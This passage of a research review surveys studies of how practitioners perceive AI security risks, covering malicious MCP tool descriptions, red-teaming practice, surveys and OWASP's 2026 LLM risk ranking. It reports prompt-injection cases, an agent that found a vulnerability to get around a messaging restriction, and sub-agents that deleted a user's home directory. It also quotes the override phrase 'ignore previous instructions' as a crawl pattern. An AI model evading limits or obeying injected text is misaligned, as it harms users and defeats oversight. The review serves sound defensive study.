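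Most of the 20 participants were developers, researchers and students, and six had security roles. Two were ordinary users with no experience in software engineering or AI. The team recruited through university mailing lists and research institutes, then asked participants to suggest others. Eighteen participants already knew something about MCP, and everyone received a short briefing. The researchers then sent them to an imitation site that listed 13 servers, where they could read the descriptions, source code and setup instructions. Four of the servers were malicious and showed subtle signs of it.

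In the first task, participants chose servers for a travel-planning agent and did not know that any were malicious. They chose 3.15 on average, and 15 of the 20 chose at least one malicious server. That sounds alarming, but someone who picked three of the 13 at random would get at least one malicious server about 71% of the time:

1 − (9/13 × 8/12 × 7/11) ≈ 0.71

The participants therefore did about as well as they would have by choosing at random. The selection of servers also affected the result, because one of the malicious servers posed as a weather service, which is an obvious thing to want in a travel planner. So the 75% figure isn't an estimate of how often people install malicious servers in real life. It does suggest that safety played little part in the participants' choices. One researcher said, "I focus more on the functional implementation of these servers."

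In the second task, Song and colleagues told participants that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked them to identify those four. One person found all four and eight found none. The average was 1.15, slightly below the 1.23 expected from marking four servers at random. This comparison is rough because they do not report how many harmless servers people marked by mistake. People in security roles found 2.2 on average, compared with 0.7 for everyone else, but there were only six of them, and one, who had between three and five years of experience, found none.

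In the third task, the researchers identified the four malicious servers and asked participants how each one worked. Nobody explained all four correctly. Participants with security experience explained 1.7 correctly on average, and the others 0.8.

The interviews help to explain the scores. Fourteen participants had looked for malicious servers by checking source code for file operations, connections to outside addresses and deliberately obscure passages. These checks are good for finding ordinary malware, but a reviewer looking for suspicious function calls may miss a malicious sentence in a tool's description. The model reads the description as part of its text, so a plain English sentence there can work as an instruction. Song and colleagues found that even people with security and development experience had limited awareness of this danger. Three participants asked a language model to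 review the code. It found some suspicious functions, but one of the three said it had mistaken malicious instructions for normal tool descriptions.

The start-up participant who talked about keys when asked about evasion also applied ordinary security knowledge to a model. The MCP study measured, on a small scale, how much such knowledge helps. Its participants chose tools on a site they knew was a simulation, with none of their own data at risk, so they might have been more careful at work.

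### Engineers who know and carry on

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners at 12 organisations between February and May 2026. All worked on agents that write, test or maintain software, and 15 were at large technology companies. The researchers then surveyed 80 other practitioners about the findings.

Security came up when participants discussed what they had given up for performance, although it was not one of the interview's main topics. They said teams were sometimes reluctant to add safeguards that might slow an agent down, even when they recognised the danger. "Everyone knows it is dangerous," said one, who added that for the sake of efficiency "we run with our eyes closed". Another compared AI-written code to a landmine that might eventually go off, and said there was no choice but to keep moving.

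Two participants described accidents. In one, an agent that was supposed to obey a restriction on broadcasting messages spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and got around the restriction. In the other, an agent started several thousand sub-agents. Their working text grew longer than the models could take in at once, the original instructions dropped out, and the sub-agents deleted the user's home directory.

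Neither story involves an attacker, yet the builders wanted much the same remedy that security specialists recommend against prompt injection, which is to enforce the most important limits outside the model. Software can inspect each tool call before it runs, give the agent only the access it needs, confine it to an isolated environment, and require a person's approval for dangerous actions. Of the 12 practices in the survey, this one had the third-highest rating, with 80.8% of respondents considering it effective. The lowest-rated practice, letting AI maintain code that people no longer understood, received 53.9%, so respondents were not simply approving everything. However, they were judging whether the practice works, not reporting whether they had adopted it.

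A limit designed for accidents won't always stop an attack. Builders who think only about accidents could choose the right kind of defence but leave a gap that an attacker would look for. For example, a sandbox may protect the user's files but still let the agent send messages, because the team hasn't yet had a problem with an agent sending one by mistake.

No participant quoted by Lyu and colleagues mentions prompt injection. This means little, because the interviewers asked how people build agents, and the article details only 11 of the 52 findings from the analysis.

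The interviews are more useful as evidence of why teams leave out defences. Unlike most of the freelancers in the earlier study, some of these builders had faced the choice of whether to include them. They said they knew about a risk but accepted it because of pressure to deliver, so teaching them about it again would probably not change much.

They also reported that an agent's behavior can change when the provider updates its model, even though the team has changed nothing. Ordinary software rarely has this problem. Safeguards that depend on how the model tends to respond need retesting after each update, while permissions that the surrounding software enforces are less affected.

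### What red teamers count as a vulnerability

With language models, "red teaming" often means trying to make the model produce harmful text, which is closer to jailbreaking than to breaking into a computer. Two interview studies asked red teamers what they were looking for, and neither group had a settled answer.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. The researchers excluded work on security exploits and code generation when recruiting, so the interviews are weak evidence of how red teamers in general regard prompt injection.

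Twenty of the 22 participants thought of red teaming as a search for prompts that make the model fail, within a space of possible prompts far too big to cover. They judged their work by its attack success rate, how much of the space it covered, and how varied the prompts were. The other two treated red teaming as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or self-contradiction, against examples that people had already labelled. Nineteen participants tested single prompts, although a model that refuses a dangerous request may comply after a longer conversation has disguised the request's purpose.

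Measuring an attack success rate requires defining success, which participants found surprisingly difficult. A model might refuse in its first sentence and then answer anyway. An attack might work once and fail on the next attempt. A model asked how to build a bomb might give made-up instructions that could not hurt anyone. Suppose a model receives 100 dangerous requests, refuses 60, gives useless made-up answers to 30 and answers 10 accurately. The attack success rate is 40% if every answer counts as a success and 10% if only accurate answers do.

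The law made some cases harder to judge. Two participants were unsure whether a model violated copyright by quoting an Ed Sheeran song on request, and so whether this counted as a successful attack. Another could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

Many participants used another language model to make these judgements because they had too many answers to read. One had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats. But an automatic judge can score the same prompt differently on different occasions, and its scores depend on its own definition of harm.

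Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China, more than half of whom had done it for less than a year. The two who worked for outside contractors described their job much as computer security testers would, as imitating hackers to find flaws in networks and systems. An employee of a technology company emphasised testing how systems and their users react. Others saw themselves as something like content moderators who start work before the product is released. Two teams could therefore both report that they had "red-teamed" a product even if one had looked for a way into the system and the other had checked whether it would produce offensive comments.

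### Who decides which harms to test

Participants who reused a dataset usually adopted its categories of harm. Anyone who builds on BeaverTails, a popular dataset, starts from its 14 categories of harmful questions. One participant who had used BeaverTails complained that most of its more than 100 harmful actions repeated the same few in different words.

Even participants who borrowed a list made their own choices about what to include. One preferred prompts about illegal activity to prompts about fake celebrity news, which they considered less severe. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a dataset because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. A team building a dataset about social stigmas asked people for examples, read papers, and kept the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. None of these decisions is obviously wrong,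 but a model that passes the resulting test has been tested only for the harms that a few people, nearly all of them computer scientists, thought worth including. None of the 22 participants had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

In companies, the list may come from someone else. One of Ren and colleagues' participants, an outside expert testing a government chatbot, received between four and five thousand sensitive keywords compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms. He had to write prompts and see whether the chatbot would reproduce any of the keywords. At a social media company, four people divided a keyword list among themselves and discussed only what was on it. Testing against a list makes it easy to show a regulator that the work has been done, but it would not reveal that an outsider's text could make the chatbot take a harmful action without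 using any forbidden words.

Such lists partly reflect Chinese regulation, and red teamers elsewhere may have more freedom. The incentive behind the lists is less specific to China. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that regulators were unlikely to single out one firm when violations were common, so the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant in its industry.

### Whether anyone acts on the findings

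Finding a vulnerability helps only if someone then changes the system. Eleven participants in Ren and colleagues' study said red teaming began after the software was built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. A serious finding at that stage could delay the launch.

One contractor's team was testing weather-prediction software and generated false disaster warnings. Managers were amused at first and thought the warnings might make good publicity on social media. Then the team got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied it with data. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. According to the contractor, the defenders couldn't fix the problem because it lay in the system's architecture. Another contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win.

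The red teams were also small and often junior. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. It is hard for people in that position to insist that a product needs a redesign.

Closeness to the developers also narrowed what red teamers tested. One participant thought that internal red teamers, knowing how their colleagues had trained a model, tended to follow the paths the developers expected. Another recalled a manager telling the team not to bother with attacks already documented online, since the engineers would have fixed those. The manager's assumption makes sense for ordinary bugs with published patches, but not for prompt injection, which has been documented online for years and has no such patch.

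These are the red teamers' own accounts, and the managers might have told the stories differently. A manager may also have good reasons to stop a test that interferes with working sensors. But late testing seems especially unsuited to prompt injection, because useful fixes include taking a tool away from an agent or cutting off the agent's access to private data. A team can make these changes fairly easily during design. In the last week before release, the same changes may remove the feature that the company has been advertising.

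### Who names the threat and who has to fix it

| Group | Threats they described | Who they thought should act |
|---|---|---|
| SOC staff (Thurner and colleagues) | Over-reliance and leaks; many added prompt injection or data poisoning | Their own organisation for data and checking; the provider for bias |
| People choosing MCP servers (Song and colleagues) | Suspicious code, file access and outside connections | Mostly the sites that list the servers |
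| Agent builders (Lyu and colleagues) | Agents that evade limits or destroy files | Builders, who often put speed first |
| Dataset makers (Alvarado Garcia and colleagues) | Harmful answers | No shared view; several wanted to help repair what they found |
| Red teamers in China (Ren and colleagues) | Harmful or banned content; for contractors, flaws in the system | Developers and defenders, if managers allow it |

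The differences in the second column come partly from the researchers' selection criteria. Dataset makers talked about harmful answers after a recruitment process that had excluded security exploits, and Ren and colleagues left out two people whose testing concerned faulty textiles rather than harm to users. The table therefore does not show that red teamers are less aware of prompt injection than SOC staff.

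In Microsoft's interviews around 2019, a security analyst called attacks on models "futuristic". A few years later, many SOC staff in another study mentioned such attacks without being asked about them. Some of this change is because the later study accepted only people with experience of language models, but security teams have probably also become more aware of the attacks. The MCP study suggests that this awareness does not necessarily help someone spot a malicious instruction in a tool's description.

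Like the start-up engineers and freelancers, these participants had no settled view of who is responsible. One head of security asked who would answer for a language model's mistake: the analyst, the SOC manager, the head of security or the vendor. An engineer who worried that a biased model would overlook rare attacks said that it was "really not up to us", because another company had trained it. In the MCP study, 80% of participants thought that the listing sites should act as gatekeepers, and at least 14 of the 20 said that star ratings, verified icons and similar assurances made them less vigilant. Song and colleagues found that the sites often fail to audit new servers thoroughly, so users who rely on a verified icon may be trusting a server that nobody has checked.

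The people who named prompt injection as a threat often had different jobs from the people best able to limit it. SOC staff can restrict a product's permissions if the product lets them, but some saw ready-made tools as their only realistic option. The builders decide which tools an agent has and what checks apply before its output leads to an action. The SOC has to respond when an attack gets through, and one red teamer there asked for "incident response playbooks for LLM attacks".

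## What surveys of practitioners and businesses have counted

Several teams have sent questionnaires to larger groups to find out how common practitioners' beliefs about attacks are. In most of these surveys, as in the interviews, people chose whether to take part, and a larger sample does not correct the bias this can introduce. The four surveys of individuals described here also covered only older attacks, such as poisoning and evasion, and not prompt injection.

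### How many people had heard of the attacks

For *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Boenisch, Battis and colleagues ran an online questionnaire between July and October 2020, advertising it on social media and in machine-learning groups. Of the 1,471 people who followed the link, 94 finished, and 83 remained after the team removed students. Most worked in Europe. The team told participants in the introduction that the survey was about security and privacy, and did not pay them, so people who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to finish.

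The questionnaire named four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, and briefly explained each one for people who knew it by another name. Even so, 24% of participants had never heard of any of the four, though more than half had heard of each one. Between 10% and 20% gave the strongest answer for each attack. Boenisch and colleagues describe that answer in one place as having implemented a defence and in another as having implemented the attack, so it is unclear how many participants had done anything about the attacks.

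Participants also went through a list of 14 defences. Up to half had implemented the familiar ones, such as access control and data cleaning. Most did not know the methods that protect privacy inside a model, including differential privacy.

The team combined 13 of these 18 attacks and defences into an awareness score, which runs from 0 for the least aware participant to 1 for the most aware. The median was 0.39, but this does not show that awareness was low, because the score only compares participants with each other. Even if all 83 had been experts, the least aware of them would still have scored 0. A quarter of participants had never heard of any of the attacks, which is better evidence of low awareness.

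The awareness score is more useful for comparing groups. It rose with years of machine learning experience (a correlation of 0.36), and people who built their own models or tools scored higher than people who only applied existing ones. Academic degrees and company size made no significant difference. About 65% of participants said that securing their models was important or very important, but this answer barely correlated with the score (0.07). While 73% had learned about the subject through practice, only 30% had learned about it at university.

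### What respondents count as an attack

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger survey by a team that included two of the researchers behind the start-up interviews. The team recruited 139 respondents, mostly machine-learning engineers, researchers and data scientists, through personal contacts, direct messages and online communities.

They asked whether participants had already experienced a "circumvention" of the AI in their products or workflows. Twenty-four people, or 17%, said yes. The team then asked for a description of the most severe case, and the answers give a rather different impression:

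| What the 24 people described | Number |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another ordinary attack, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |

Only five people, under 4% of the sample, clearly described an attack on machine learning. Two of them described driverless cars that had misread images, and doubted that anyone had caused this deliberately. Without those two, the figure falls to about 2%. The other three described jobseekers gaming a recruitment system, models that someone had retrained to give false outputs, and workers at a partner company who stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they felt threatened by automation.

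The true figure could also be higher. Some of the nine unclear answers may have concerned real attacks, and teams that do not look for attacks, like those of the freelancers in the earlier interviews, will miss some. In answer to another question, one of the 139 participants mentioned that users tested different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared what they found. A company may count this as ordinary misuse rather than an attack on its model.

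Before naming any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked participants for the most pressing security challenges in their AI work. They labelled the answers by topic, sometimes with more than one label per answer. Fifty-two labels were for data in general, 35 for ordinary security and 21 for attacks on machine learning. Seven answers mentioned poisoning, three mentioned evasion and one mentioned model stealing. As in the interviews, people who worked on AI thought first of leaks and access control.

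### Which attacks worried them

Participants then read short descriptions of six threats and rated how relevant each was to their work, on a four-point scale from irrelevant to very relevant. One of the threats was invented to test how readily people agree that something threatening is relevant. It described training data containing a pattern that would delete the model after training.

| Threat, in the order shown | Mean score, all 139 | 40 who had taken a course on such attacks | 99 who had not |
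|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.37 | 2.88 | 2.17 |
| Evasion | 1.99 | 2.65 | 1.73 |
| Backdoor | 1.76 | 2.38 | 1.51 |
| Invented threat | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Membership inference | 1.71 | 2.40 | 1.42 |
| Model stealing | 1.71 | 2.35 | 1.44 |

The researchers also assigned a number to replies without a rating, such as "I don't know", and included these in the means. A mean of 2.37 therefore does not correspond to a point on the scale, and the scores are useful only for comparison.

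Poisoning ranked first, as it had in Microsoft's interviews. But every participant saw the threats in the same order, and excluding the invented threat, the overall scores never rose from one threat to the next. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that participants may have grown tired, but in the main text they present poisoning's first place as confirmation of Microsoft's result. Randomizing the order for each participant would have separated the effect of tiredness from participants' views of the threats.

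The last two columns compare participants by whether they had taken a lecture or intensive course on adversarial machine learning, although the article calls the difference an effect of knowledge. Those who had were significantly more concerned about all five real attacks. Their score for the invented threat was not significantly higher, which suggests that they were not just more anxious about everything.

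There are at least two reasons to be cautious about this gap. The tiny score for the invented threat makes it likely that replies such as "I don't understand" counted as low numbers. If so, part of the gap may only mean that trained people were able to answer. People may also have taken a course because they were already worried, which Grosse and colleagues compare to a chicken-and-egg problem.

Participants who considered an attack irrelevant usually gave a reason specific to their own system. Fourteen said outsiders could not access their training data, and nine said poisoning did not apply to their use of AI. One of these nine trained models on data from the company's own clinical studies, which is a sensible reason to worry less. Other answers showed confusion about evasion. Five people cited the quality of their training data when dismissing it, although evasion happens after training.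 Six who considered it relevant described it as an ordinary failure rather than a security problem.

### Who has more defences

Grosse and colleagues also gave participants a list of seven approaches to AI security and counted how many each organisation used. The approaches were documentation, guidelines, mitigations, fail-safe plans, a human in the loop, incident response and security testing. Organisations used more of them if they had experienced a circumvention, if they had used models for longer, or if the participant thought an attack in the next 12 months was likely. Company size made no difference to the number used.

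This may be because people install defences once they have been attacked or expect to be. The defences may also have come first, since a company with incident response and security testing is more likely to notice an attack. "Experienced a circumvention" means any of the 24 positive answers, including the cryptocurrency miners and the data breaches. A page of guidelines and a full programme of security testing each count as one approach, so a higher number does not necessarily mean a safer system.

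People who had taken a course on attacks reported an average of 3.45 approaches, compared with 2.72 for everyone else. This is the survey's most relevant comparison for anyone deciding whether to pay for training, but the evidence is weak. The main text gives a p-value of 0.0024, meaning that a difference this large would be very unlikely if there were no real link. The appendix gives 0.05, which matches the published test statistic. The researchers ran more than 50 tests and report no correction for multiple testing, so a borderline result is hard to rely on.

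### Whether outsiders can reach the model

A common reason for dismissing an attack was that outsiders could not access the system. To find out how often this is true, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do to their systems. The researchers compared the answers with the assumptions academic papers make about attackers. They recruited participants between April and July 2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

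| Attack | What an outsider needs | Participants whose system allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Access to the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Access to the training data, and a way to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, using the model's internals | The model itself, and a way to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, without the internals | A way to submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | A way to submit inputs and see the outputs | 35.3% |
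| Membership inference | A way to submit inputs and see the outputs | 37.3% |

These are percentages of all participants, about a quarter of whom left at least one access question blank, so the real shares may be higher. Another quarter said outsiders had no access to the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the model. Participants who said their systems were closed may often have been right, but roughly a third of the systems accepted inputs from outsiders, which is all several attacks require. The freelancer who thought attackers would need backend access was working with a fairly common kind of system.

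Academic papers tended to overstate the attacker's access. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 assumed that the attacker could change between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of participants took that share of their data from public sources, where a stranger might alter it. Most took either much less or much more. Of 40 papers on model stealing, 25 assumed that the attacker could make between 100 and 100,000 queries, a range that only about 12% of participants allowed. Over a third of participants allowed no queries, and about 16% set no limit.

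The statement that outsiders cannot access a company's training data can also be true but misleading. Among participants who said this about their own data, just over half took some of it from public sources, and 10% took more than three-quarters of it from there. An attacker could alter the data at a public source and wait for the company to download it, without breaking into the company's storage. Almost half of all participants also adapted models that somebody else had trained, which gives an attacker another place to plant a backdoor.

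Survey answers about language models would have a similar gap. A survey about prompt injection would have to ask who can write the material a model reads, as well as who can use the model. For example, a mail assistant's owner may be the only person who can log in to it, but any stranger can send it an email.

The survey also tested whether people who knew more about AI security ran less exposed systems. It found no significant correlation between knowledge and access to the data or the model, the number of queries allowed, or any other feature tested. Here the researchers did correct for the number of tests, lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0009 for 56 tests. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model and the application may determine how open a system is. A company that sells predictions has to let customers query its model, however much its engineers know,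 so the result does not show that knowledge is useless.

They also estimate a margin of error of about six percentage points, but that estimate is valid only for a random sample, and their sample came largely from LinkedIn and online communities.

### Twelve professionals and six tests

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) report an online survey of 12 people in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. The statistics do not support the paper's finding that professionals with a background in cybersecurity are more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning makes no such difference. If the finding were true, it would be a good reason to concentrate security training on machine-learning engineers.

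The researchers recruited participants through a conference for women in cybersecurity in March 2023 and a message board for their university's alumni, so the answers are probably much older than the paper. The researchers tested whether participants' concern was linked to six aspects of their background (experience and education in security, in machine learning and in privacy), and counted a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a link.

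If there are no real links, each test at a threshold of 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and six independent tests have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of at least one. The 26% is approximate here because the six tests are not fully independent: they use the same 12 people and the same answers about concern. The Bonferroni correction, a common precaution, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 6, or about 0.0083.

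Three published p-values are below 0.05: security experience (0.017), security education (0.035) and privacy education (0.001). Only the last is below the corrected threshold. According to both the text and the table, privacy education was linked to concern and privacy experience was not. However, the 0.001 is an arithmetic mistake, and the formula printed with the result gives 0.177.

There is also a more basic error. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small samples, but stopped halfway through it. Take security education. Seven of the 12 people had it and five did not. Four of the 12 rated security as extremely relevant to machine learning, seven as moderately relevant and one as relevant. If education had nothing to do with the ratings, any seven of the 12 people would be equally likely to be the educated ones, and there are 792 ways to choose seven people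 from 12. Of these, 28 produce exactly the split that the researchers observed:

28 / 792 ≈ 0.035

That is the number in the paper, but it is only the probability of this one split. A p-value also has to include every other split that is at least as unlikely, because those would have counted as evidence of a link too. There are 29 more ways to produce such splits:

(28 + 29) / 792 ≈ 0.07

Completing the calculation for all six tests gives the following results.

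| Background | Published value | Correct p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Security experience | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Security education | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Machine-learning experience | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Machine-learning education | 0.056 | 0.07 |
| Privacy experience | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Privacy education | 0.001 | 0.73 |

None of the six is significant, even without the Bonferroni correction. The contrast between security and machine learning has also disappeared, because education in either subject now gives the same p-value.

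The results also point in the opposite direction from what the paper reports, though with only 12 people this is probably chance. The paper's measure of "concern" was a rating of how relevant security is to machine learning. Only one of the seven people with a security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without one. In a mislabelled table that appears to cover machine-learning education, three of the four people who had it chose "extremely relevant", compared with one of the other eight.

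A sample of 12 is also too small to rule out a link, because only a very lopsided split could have been statistically significant. The written answers are more useful, in the way that interviews are. About two-thirds of participants expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance, and the analyst at the bank had the same worry. Seven said they kept up with threats, most often through social media. None mentioned capture-the-flag exercises, the hacking games that the researchers later tried with students.

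Small errors like these can spread when later papers cite a result without checking it. Kakkad and colleagues describe the study by Boenisch and colleagues as interviews with 72 participants, but it was a questionnaire completed by 83.

### What businesses say they do

Surveys of businesses can avoid the problem of volunteers by choosing businesses at random, as the UK government does every year. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, the research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. Ipsos weighted the answers by business size, sector and region to represent all UK businesses except sole traders and those with no IT.

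About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of those, 24%, or roughly 7% of all businesses, said they had cyber security practices or processes to manage AI's risks. According to *Government publish the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026*, a summary by the trade association techUK, almost half of businesses said that AI was not currently relevant to them.

An earlier government survey, from 2024, covered 350 businesses and found that nearly half had no security practices specific to AI. This result and the later one do not show that the share of businesses with such practices fell from about half to a quarter.

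The newer percentage includes businesses that are only considering AI and so have nothing to secure yet. Suppose 40 out of 100 businesses in this group already use AI, half of those 40 have security practices, and none of the other 60 do. The percentage would be 20%, even though half of the businesses using AI have security practices. The mix of companies also affects the percentage. More than half of the businesses in the newer survey had fewer than ten employees, and weighting increases their influence because most UK businesses are that small. The older figure is the share of businesses without practices, and subtracting it from 100% does not give the share with practices if some respondents did not know.

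The wording also matters because a business may have a general process that covers AI but none specific to it. DSIT and the Home Office added the AI questions to their annual survey in this edition, so there are no earlier figures to compare. Identifying a trend will require asking the same question in later years, preferably with separate results for businesses that already use AI.

The 24% figure is also weak evidence of protection against prompt injection. A business could answer yes because it forbids staff to paste customer records into a chatbot, but that rule would not stop an assistant from following instructions in a hostile email.

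Other answers in the survey suggest that it may be hard for good advice to reach these businesses. Many small companies probably get AI as part of a product they buy, so they would need to ask the supplier what the AI can read and do. Only 15% of businesses reviewed the security risks posed by their immediate suppliers. When asked where they had looked for guidance, 27% mentioned outside consultants or IT providers, and 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre, which published David C's warning about prompt injection. If consultants think a filter can fix prompt injection, many of their clients will probably think so too.

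### Why vendors' polls are weaker evidence

Companies that sell security products also publish polls about AI risks. The government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025 technical report* lists weaknesses common in other cyber security surveys. Some surveys cover only organisations large enough to employ security or IT specialists. Some spread their sample over many countries, leaving few respondents in each. Others collect answers only online, or use samples that are only partly representative.

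A survey that leaves out small companies can give a badly wrong impression of businesses in general, even if its figures for large companies are accurate. In the official survey, 48% of large businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 12% of those with fewer than ten employees.

A company that sells protection for AI models also has a commercial reason to prefer broad questions. If such a company had run the survey of 139 practitioners, it could have announced that one in six had suffered an attack on their AI. Participants' descriptions reduce this to about one in 28, but a tick-box poll would not have collected them.

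## Expert rankings of risk compared with recorded attacks

Practitioners deciding which attacks to worry about often start with the Top 10 for LLM Applications, OWASP's ranked list of security risks in software built on language models. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is a non-profit foundation best known for a similar list about websites. For the edition it released in August 2026, OWASP checked expert opinion against records of real incidents for the first time. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the incident records.

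Each entry in OWASP's list explains a risk, describes a possible attack and recommends countermeasures. OWASP (2026) reported 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours and more than 30,000 members of the project behind the list. Downloads don't show that anyone changed a system. The list also reaches people who never open it. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an appendix maps the ten risks to nine other security frameworks, so a compliance team can turn them into a checklist. Khodayari and colleagues, who searched for instructions hidden in web pages, supported their method by citing OWASP's advice to filter for known injection phrases.

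The list is influential enough to correct misconceptions or spread them. Its founder, Steve Wilson, told the security company ReversingLabs that when the list first appeared, prompt injection felt comparable to SQL injection, a comparison David C later warned against. The 2026 edition assumes that some attacks on the model will succeed, and advises teams to design the rest of the system so that those attacks don't cause serious damage.

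### How OWASP made the 2026 list

Earlier editions relied on experts' judgement alone. For this one, the project collected 7,714 records from three public catalogues of software flaws (CVE, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV) and from AIAAIC, a database of harms involving AI. Automatic classifiers sorted the 6,639 records with enough detail. The experts' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident records for one quarter. ReversingLabs reports that the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the practitioners' collective judgement.

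| 2026 rank | Risk | Rank in previous edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or freedom to act than the task needs) | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (running up huge computing costs) | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 |
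| 9 | Weaknesses in the stores of text that a model searches | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

OWASP credits hundreds of experts with developing the list. But in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), Rock Lambros, who co-led this edition, describes the expert side of the comparison as a survey of roughly 29 practitioners. Both numbers could be right, since people can also contribute by writing or reviewing entries. Even so, 29 people is a small sample for a ranking that readers may take as the whole profession's view.

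The published weights also don't explain how prompt injection stayed in first place. If OWASP had averaged the positions with those weights, prompt injection would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. Invicti reports full agreement between the vote and the incidents on sensitive information disclosure. If disclosure came second in both, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP probably combined something other than positions, such as vote totals or broad tiers, or made an exception.

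### How closely the experts and the records agree

The project measured overall agreement with Cohen's kappa, the statistic that interview researchers use to check how far two coders agree beyond chance.

Suppose we split 20 risks into a more serious half and a less serious half, first by expert ranking and then by incident records. Two random splits would agree on about 10 of the 20, so chance agreement is 50%. If the expert and incident splits agree on 12, observed agreement is 60%, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20, a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

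OWASP's result was also 0.20, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57. At this level of confidence, the result rules out strong agreement between the experts' ranking and the incident ranking, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. The interval includes zero, so the experts' ranking may match the incident ranking no better than a random one would, but it also includes values that researchers usually call moderate agreement.

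OWASP's interval is probably this wide, despite the 6,639 incidents, because kappa here compares categories of risk, and there are only a few of those. In the example with 20 risks, the standard approximation gives a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.56, almost the same as OWASP's. Thousands more incidents would make the incident ranking more reliable but wouldn't narrow OWASP's interval much.

Kappa also doesn't show where the disagreements are. The rankings from experts and records largely agreed on excessive agency as well as sensitive information disclosure. Experts ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the records. This disagreement runs in the opposite direction from the one on prompt injection, and Invicti calls it the widest gap in the list. The choice of databases probably contributed to it, because a chatbot's false answer falls within the scope of a database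 of AI harms but mostly outside that of a catalogue of software flaws.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Experts may overrate prompt injection because it is vivid. A demonstration in which one email takes over an assistant is easier to remember than a report with a wrong number. Kumar and colleagues suspected that memories of the Tay chatbot had a similar effect on the people Microsoft interviewed.

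The databases may also omit most prompt injections. A CVE entry describes a flaw in a specific version of a product, and Lambros argues that prompt injection rarely fits this form. The model is working as designed, but on untrustworthy text. There may be no affected version to list and no patch to release, and the vendor may not agree that there is a flaw. Victims may not notice the attack either, because monitoring tools usually detect errors and crashes, and a model that follows a malicious instruction can still produce a fluent, confident answer.

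Labeling could also explain some of the gap. When the bake-sale message got Maria's assistant to forward her mail, the cause was prompt injection, the unnecessary sending tool was excessive agency, and the result was disclosure of sensitive information. If a classifier gives each incident only one label, putting such cases under disclosure or agency lowers the count for prompt injection. This would produce roughly the pattern that OWASP found.

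Experts may be forecasting attacks rather than describing the past year, in which case a low count of past incidents would not prove them wrong. By Wilson's account, the Top 10 began when its risks were still theoretical, so its voters have long had to think about attacks that had not yet happened.

OWASP prefers another explanation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its report as saying that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This may be true of some teams, but it is hard to test with incident records alone, because on this reasoning either a high or a low count would support ranking prompt injection first. Organisations presumably also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive data, yet those leaks appear in the records about as often as experts expect.

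### Instructions hidden in web pages

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by searching for attacks directly instead of relying on reports. Khodayari and colleagues searched the pages at 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then checked the matches, partly by hand, because a tutorial about prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack. Fewer than half of the matches in the archive were real instructions to a model. These appeared on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, and on 285 of 24.8 million hosts.

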